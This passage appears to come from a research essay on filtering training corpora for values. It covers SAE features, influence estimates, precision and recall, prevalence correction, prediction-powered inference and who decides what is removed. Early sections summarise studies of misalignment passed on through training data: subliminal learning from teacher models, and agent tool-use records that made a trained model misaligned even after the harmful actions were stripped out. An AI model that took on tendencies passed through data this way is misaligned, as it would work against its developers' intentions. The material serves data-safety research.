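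It is less clear that the student acquires a value from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preferences have used teachers that like the thing being tested. A student that names owls may therefore have acquired a liking for owls, or only a tendency to mention them. Training a student on the output of a teacher that hated owls would help distinguish the two.

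This risk is smaller for someone filtering a pretraining corpus than for a developer who, in a later stage, continues to train a model on text from a closely related model. People wrote most of the text in a typical web corpus, so most of it did not come from a model with related weights. A new model also starts from new random weights, so even text from the developer's previous model should have only the weak effect shown in the lower rows of the table.

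*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives a realistic example from fine-tuning. A language model prompted to behave badly generated records of an AI agent using tools. A model trained on these records still became misaligned when the harmful actions were removed from them. The study suggests that the tendency is spread thinly through the data, perhaps in the choice and order of tools, but it did not establish where. For such cases, developers can record which model generated each document and under what instructions, since the tendency may not be detectable from the document itself.

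### Content and influence

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, while what they want to remove is text that makes a model better at medicine. *Influence methods* aim at the second target directly. They estimate how much a given document changes a given behaviour, as Brunet and colleagues did for bias in word embeddings. Most of them use gradients to avoid retraining without each document in turn. One training step on document z changes a behaviour score m by about

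change in m ≈ −η (∇m · ∇L(z))

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L(z) lists how quickly that loss rises as each weight increases. ∇m lists the same rates for the behaviour, and η is the step size. Full influence functions also account for the rest of the data, which may move the weights back towards their earlier values.

Suppose m measures a model's approval of obedience, with ∇m = (1, 2) and η = 0.01. The model already predicts a sermon on obedience almost perfectly, so the sermon's gradient is only (−0.1, 0), and training on it raises m by 0.001. A list of numbers has the gradient (0, −1) and raises m by 0.02, 20 times as much. A filter based on features would remove the sermon and keep the list.

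The same document can also influence one model more than another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied several models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, and the most influential examples differed between models. Filtering by influence worked better than filtering by a rubric for how wrong and how assertive the advice was, even though the rubric scores were somewhat correlated with influence. The study found no convincing explanation for why some examples were more influential. It also did not check its estimates against true influence, because measuring that would have required retraining many times.

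Content can still be a useful guide. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered fine-tuning data using signals from a program that predicts misalignment from the text. On 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed content moderation, this filter added the least misalignment of the four options compared, or tied for the least, in all four models tested. Removing a random half of the conversations was the worst option for three of the models, worse even than removing nothing. On a more realistic test with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped.

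Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that a ranking of documents by influence is useful only for the training run that produced it. But if researchers can identify a property the influential documents share, they can look for it in new data and test whether it matters there. Matlin and colleagues warn that three claims need separate evidence: that some documents contributed to a behaviour, that a given property explains why, and that selecting for the property will help in a later training run.

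SAE features could supply candidates for the second claim. *Concept Influence* (2026) used influence scores to choose which training examples to remove, and SAE features to help describe the chosen examples. Standard influence functions gave high scores to syntactically relevant examples, while a concept-based variant found examples closer in meaning to the misbehaviour. Removing small sets of influential examples reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models.

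### Selecting text by its SAE features

Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to evaluate filtering, in which researchers use SAE features to select pretraining text for a *value*, remove it, train a new model and measure whether the value changed. Similar studies use features to select training data, but to improve performance rather than change values. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *Follow the Features* use them to choose fine-tuning examples. *Matched Data, Better Models* (Das, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose pretraining data for models that link images and captions, by matching the mix of features in a target dataset.

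Rathi and Radford's experiment comes closest to testing whether removing flagged text changes a model's values, since they used SAE features to help filter pretraining text and then trained new models. They also trained classifiers on a language model's labels for whole sentences or documents, and filters built on those classifiers were only slightly less effective, so the SAE features were not essential.

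Rathi and Radford also tested how labeling errors affect the filter. Their best classifier disagreed with the SAE-based labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Classifiers for values perform far worse even without added errors. The best system for Schwartz's 19 values had an average F1 of only 0.33, compared with 0.89 for Rathi and Radford's medical classifier.

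A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text. This worked for medicine because large enough models could relearn other subjects from what was left, though every model lost some general ability. For obedience, the extra text removed would include much of the mockery and criticism of obedience, since these share most of their vocabulary with praise of it.

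## What evidence a filtering decision needs

A feature can make too many mistakes to be used for deleting text and still be very good at finding text to read. So the evidence someone needs before relying on a feature depends on whether they want to explore a corpus, publish a figure about it or delete part of it.

Take an invented corpus of 10 million documents, of which 0.5% endorse the view that wives should obey their husbands. A feature is active in 90% of the documents that endorse this view and, by mistake, in 2% of the rest:

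| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the view | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Do not endorse it | 199,000 | 9,751,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 244,000 | 9,756,000 | 10,000,000 |

Although the feature rarely misclassifies a document, only about 18% of the documents it flags endorse the view. This is because documents that don't endorse the view outnumber those that do by 199 to 1.

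A developer could truthfully call this feature 98% accurate, because it sorts 9,796,000 documents correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) discusses this problem in European law, which requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word. The paper recommends reporting precision and recall instead. For this feature, precision is 18% and recall is 90%.

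The checks should increase with the consequences of a mistake:

| Check | Exploring | Publishing a figure | Deleting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged documents | needed | needed | needed |
| Planted text with a known answer | to claim absence | needed | needed |
| Hand-coded random sample | not needed | needed | needed |
| Recurrence across SAEs | not needed | for uncorrected counts | needed |
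| Null comparison | not needed | for differences found by search | needed |
| Minimal pairs | not needed | to explain errors | needed |
| Retraining trial | not needed | not needed | needed |

Measurement theory supports this kind of grading. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats validity as a matter of degree that depends partly on the consequences of using a measurement. In one of its examples, a ruler can measure a person's standing height well, but a designer who uses that height to place a kitchen counter may put the counter out of reach of somebody in a wheelchair.

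### Exploring a corpus

An analyst who reads 50 random documents from the invented corpus has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one that endorses the view. Fifty documents flagged by the feature would contain about nine. The feature works well for finding examples, even if its label is wrong or it would not appear in another SAE, because the analyst reads the flagged documents.

If the feature flags no documents, the analyst has nothing to read. Before reporting that nobody in the corpus endorses the view, the analyst should test the feature on planted documents that do endorse it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that missed most faults, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate is almost no evidence of how common the faults are.

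### Correcting a count

An auditor who published the flagged share, 2.44%, as the share of documents that endorse the view would overstate it almost fivefold. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and often use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways in which a test can come out positive. Let p be the prevalence, s the share of endorsing documents that the feature flags, and f the share of other documents that it flags by mistake. The flagged share q is then

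q = s p + f (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + p (s − f), and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, p = (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.005, the correct 0.5%. If s and f were equal, the formula would divide by zero, because a feature equally active in both kinds of document cannot be used to tell them apart.

Now suppose the auditor moves to a second corpus of the same size, where 0.5% of documents again endorse the view. This corpus has fewer of the wedding blogs that confuse the feature, so its false-positive rate is 1.5%. The feature flags 194,250 documents, or 1.9425%. With the old error rates, the correction gives

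p = (0.019425 − 0.02) / 0.88 ≈ −0.00065

or about −0.07%. A corpus can't contain a negative number of documents, so the old error rates must be wrong for it. With the new false-positive rate, the formula gives 0.5% again.

Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. An auditor who did this would report no endorsements in the second corpus, which contains 50,000, and would lose the warning that a negative result gives.

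Often there is no warning. If the false-positive rate in the second corpus were 2.5%, the old correction would give 1.07%, which looks plausible but is more than double the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a correction that assumed equal error rates favoured the worse of two models with high confidence. A language model had judged both models' answers to biology questions, and was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one of the models.

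Researchers still reuse error rates measured on other data because measuring new ones takes work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's errors on a set of review pairs that included no human–human pairs, then applied those error rates to human–human pairs. The paper calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

In *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argue that good performance on one collection of texts never guarantees it on another, so researchers have to validate a method each time they use it. They give the example of word lists for measuring tone, which usually count "cancer" and "crude" as negative, although health-care and oil companies use these words in ordinary business reports.

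For a rare view, the auditor also has to measure the false-positive rate very precisely. Suppose coders read 1,000 documents that do not endorse the view, and the feature flagged 20 of them. The estimated rate is 2%, but its uncertainty alone gives the corrected prevalence a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, as large as the prevalence itself. Edwards and colleagues give a similar example, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mainly because the study that measured those errors included only 32 people without HIV.

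### Combining flags with hand codes

The auditor can avoid borrowed error rates by having people code a random sample of the corpus itself. *Prediction-powered inference* then uses the sample to measure how far the flags are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula that amounts to

estimate = flagged share of corpus − (flagged share of sample − endorsing share of sample)

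If the feature flags 24 of 1,000 sampled documents and the coders find that five of the 1,000 endorse the view, the estimate is 2.44% − (2.4% − 0.5%) = 0.54%. This estimate is right on average however good the feature is, but a worse feature makes it less precise.

With this feature, the basic method gives a less precise estimate than the coders' share alone, because the false alarms add more noise than the correct flags remove. The standard error is about 0.45 points with the feature and would be 0.22 points if the auditor reported only the coders' share.

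*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the flags an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = endorsing share of sample + λ (flagged share of corpus − flagged share of sample)

This is the basic method when λ = 1 and doesn't use the flags when λ = 0. The best weight here is about 0.18, which lowers the standard error to 0.20 points, so with the feature the auditor needs about 16% less hand coding.

Flags are more useful for choosing which documents to code. Wei and colleagues recommend *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor samples flagged and unflagged documents separately and weights each group by its size. With 500 of each, the expected calculation is

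0.0244 × 18.4% + 0.9756 × 0.05% ≈ 0.5%

The standard error falls to about 0.11 points, which would take more than 4,000 purely random documents to match.

But that figure is too reassuring. Only about one unflagged document in 2,000 endorses the view, so a sample of 500 will contain none about 77% of the time. An auditor who found none couldn't conclude that the feature misses nothing, because that result is also compatible with a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, the feature would miss 58,000 documents and its recall would be only 44%.

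To find missed documents, the auditor can sample more heavily where other signals look suspicious. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Items with high risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample, but every item has some chance of selection, and the prevalence estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. Dobi and colleagues also estimate their labelling model's error rates on a sample drawn in the same way. They note that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong.

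*Design-based supervised learning* extends the idea to comparisons between groups of documents, such as different sources or years. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, require only that the auditor knows each document's chance of selection for hand coding and that no chance is zero. Each document then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (code − prediction) / chance of selection

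The second term applies only to documents that people have coded. In the stratified sample, each flagged document has a 1 in 488 chance of being selected. If the prediction for every flagged document is 0.18, an uncoded document keeps that value, while a coded one gets about 400 if it endorses the view (0.18 + 488 × 0.82) and about −88 if it doesn't (0.18 − 488 × 0.18). These values make no sense for single documents, but their average is correct, and the auditor can use them in a regression in place of the missing codes.

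Egami and colleagues tested the method on labels from a language model, with 100 hand-labelled texts per dataset. For misinformation, the model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but the prevalence calculated from its raw labels was off by 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true prevalence in only 0.6% of trials. Correction raised that to 96.2%, with a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the hand labels alone. For toxicity, where the model labelled only 56.6% of texts correctly, the correction still worked, but adding the model's labels barely reduced the error (4.9 points against 5.0). The mathematics does not depend on where the labels come from, so the method should work for SAE features too. But 100 hand-labelled texts are far too few to measure the prevalence of a view that one document in 200 endorses.

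All these methods fail if the auditor picks the feature and measures its errors on the same coded documents. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the errors will then look too small and the confidence intervals will be too narrow. To avoid this, the auditor can again split the sample, choosing the feature on one half and calculating the estimate on the other.

### What the other checks add to a published figure

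Once the auditor has corrected the figure with hand codes, it matters much less whether the feature is stable or has the right label. A different SAE might flag 3% of the corpus instead of 2.44%, but the corrected estimate would still be about 0.5%. An auditor who publishes raw counts, however, needs to show that several SAEs give similar counts.

The same is true of an auditor who searches thousands of features for the largest differences between two corpora, since nobody will hand-code a sample for each feature. The auditor needs to repeat the whole search on two random halves of one corpus as a null comparison.

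Minimal pairs help explain a feature's errors. If the feature is active on both "Wives should obey their husbands" and "Wives should never have to obey their husbands", its false-positive rate will be higher in a corpus with more feminist writing. The auditor can use this to anticipate when a correction will fail. But a test on 50 pairs can't replace the hand-coded sample, because it doesn't show how common each kind of error is in the corpus.

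Planted text helps measure recall because a random sample contains too few endorsements. A sample of 1,000 documents will contain about five, and even if the feature flags all five, its true recall could be as low as 48%. A hundred planted endorsements would narrow this range considerably. But people who write test documents tend to state the view more bluntly than ordinary writers do, so recall on planted text is probably higher than on ordinary text. The auditor should therefore include sermons, jokes and advice columns that were not written for the test.

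### Deleting text

None of these corrections helps a developer decide which documents to delete. The Rogan-Gladen formula can show that about 45,000 of the 244,000 flagged documents endorse the view, but not which ones. Egami and colleagues likewise say their method does not cover cases where individual documents must be classified.

If the developer deletes every flagged document, the share that endorses the view falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. This also removes 199,000 documents that don't endorse the view, or 2% of all such documents. Quality filters often remove far more than that, so the developer might reasonably accept the loss if the mistakes were random.

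The feature's false positives probably aren't spread evenly across the corpus. Suppose 100,000 documents criticise the view, and the feature flags 60% of them because they use the same words as endorsements. If it flags only 1.4% of the other documents that don't endorse the view, the overall false-positive rate can still be 2%. The filter would then delete 60,000 criticisms and only 45,000 endorsements. The developer therefore needs separate error rates for text that criticises the view, text that quotes or reports it, and text by or about the people it concerns. An overall rate would not show this difference, and neither would a hand-coded sample that recorded only whether each document endorsed the view.

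Jacobs and Wallach describe a medical example of such an error. Some American hospitals used a program to select patients for extra care, and it measured patients' need for care by what their care cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of illness. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Whether a feature recurs across SAEs matters more for deletion than for a corrected figure. Suppose a second SAE has a matching feature that also flags 244,000 documents, but only 150,000 of them are the same. The first SAE's random initialization would then have determined whether the other 94,000 documents it flagged were deleted. The developer could delete only documents that several SAEs flag, and measure precision and recall again for the combined rule. Agreement between SAEs would not show that the rule is right, since they could all be responding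 to the same words. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about crime prediction, where models that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will agree with one another.

The null comparison tests whether a feature selects documents better than one from a network with random weights. If it doesn't, the developer could use a keyword list instead, which others could inspect more easily.

The developer could remove many of the mistakes by having a language model read the flagged documents, 2.4% of the corpus, and decide whether each one endorses the view. If the model confirms 90% of the true endorsements and 5% of the wrongly flagged documents, 50,450 documents remain, and about 80% of them endorse the view. Recall falls to 81%. This calculation assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the feature's, which would be false if ironic documents caused errors in both, so the developer should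 hand-code a sample of the final list.

Even perfect precision would not justify the expectation that deletion changes the model, because the text that expresses a value is not always the text that teaches it. This requires a retraining trial, with at least three versions of the corpus:

- the full corpus;
- the corpus without the selected documents;
- the corpus without an equal amount of other text from the same sources.

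Without the last version, the developer could mistake the effect of losing 50,000 religious web pages for the effect of losing a particular view about marriage. The developer should write down the expected change beforehand, and train each version from several random starts to see how much models differ by chance. They should test the models both before and after the usual post-training, because filtering toxic text has had opposite effects at those two stages. They should also check whether the filtered model can still recognise the view and argue against it.

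### The cost of meeting these standards

For published figures, doing all this for every value is more practical than a developer may claim. Three people who each spend two minutes per document on 1,000 documents need 100 hours in total. The number of documents needed depends on how precise the answer has to be and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so a sample of 1,000 gives about as precise an estimate for 10 billion documents as for 10 million. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many hand codes an estimate needs, so an auditor can calculate the workload in advance. Pinterest has run a system daily for over a year in which a language model labels the samples and people check its decisions. The model's labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

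The objection is stronger for rare values. An auditor who wants a standard error of one fifth of the prevalence needs a random sample of about 5,000 documents if the prevalence is 0.5%, but about 25 million if it is one in a million. Coding only the flagged documents takes less work, but it doesn't measure how many the feature missed. For values this rare, the auditor may have to publish a minimum ("at least 300 documents") instead of a share.

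Retraining is the check that takes the most compute. Each run in the experiment on text about AI took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and a trial of three versions with three random starts each would need nine runs. Smaller models take less compute, but their results may not hold for large ones. A developer without the compute to retrain even a small model can still delete the text, but has no grounds for claiming that the model's values have improved.

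Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that their tests take time but argue that ignoring them risks serious harm. This doesn't settle how much testing a given measurement needs. A developer with a limited budget should spend most of it testing the few filters that delete the most text or affect the most contested subjects.

### Whose judgement counts

Every correction based on hand codes assumes the coders are right. But people's own values affect which values they see in a text, as Epstein and colleagues found for eight of the 19 values they studied. Suppose one panel would judge that 0.5% of the corpus endorses wives obeying their husbands, and another, which also counts jokes and old proverbs, would put it at 0.8%. Prediction-powered inference will recover 0.5% from the first panel's codes and 0.8% from the second's, each with a valid confidence interval.

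This is a real limit, but it doesn't favour using features without coders. Somebody still has to choose the feature, and the language model that labels it was trained on text that people wrote. Hand coding at least leaves written instructions and a record of who applied them. An auditor can recruit one panel of people who hold the view and another of people who oppose it, and publish both panels' results if they differ. Replacing the panels with a language model would hide the disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues for holding language models used as judges to the same tests of validity and reliability as other measurements.

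Even if both panels code every document identically, they may disagree about which ones to filter out. A supporter and an opponent of wifely obedience can agree that a sermon endorses it but disagree about whether the sermon belongs in the corpus. Better measurement won't resolve this, because they already agree about the sermon's content.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that technical disputes often hide disagreements of this kind. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer answered that a high rating meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. When the groups have different rates of rearrest, a program like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters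 more.

A developer who filters a corpus faces the same choice. Suppose 5% of religious pages and 0.1% of secular pages endorse the view, and the feature has the error rates from the first example in both groups. Even with equal error rates, about 70% of the flagged religious pages would endorse the view, compared with only 4% of the flagged secular pages. The developer could raise the secular figure by using a stricter threshold for those pages, but would then miss more of the endorsements among them.

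The threshold also reflects a value judgement. At 18% precision, the developer deletes more than four other documents for every endorsement. Many people would accept that to remove instructions on abusing children, but few would accept it to remove an opinion about taxes.

The developer usually makes these choices now because it holds the corpus. By contrast, Wei and colleagues describe a principle in European law that a platform interferes with freedom of expression when it removes a lawful post, so the removal needs a basis in law, and the people affected should be able to influence that law through elections. The comparison with training data is imperfect because a page left out of a corpus stays online, where its author can still reach readers. But the people who use the model and the people it describes still have an interest in what it learned.

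Keeping everything is not neutral either, since the crawler and the quality filters have already favoured some writers over others. A developer who removes text because of its values could publish the list of values it treats as faults, the coding instructions, the error rates for different kinds of text and a sample of what it deleted. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that used a statistical model of teachers' effectiveness in decisions about their jobs, often without giving them any way to contest the results. Unlike those teachers, the author of a deleted web page would normally never find out that their work had been scored.
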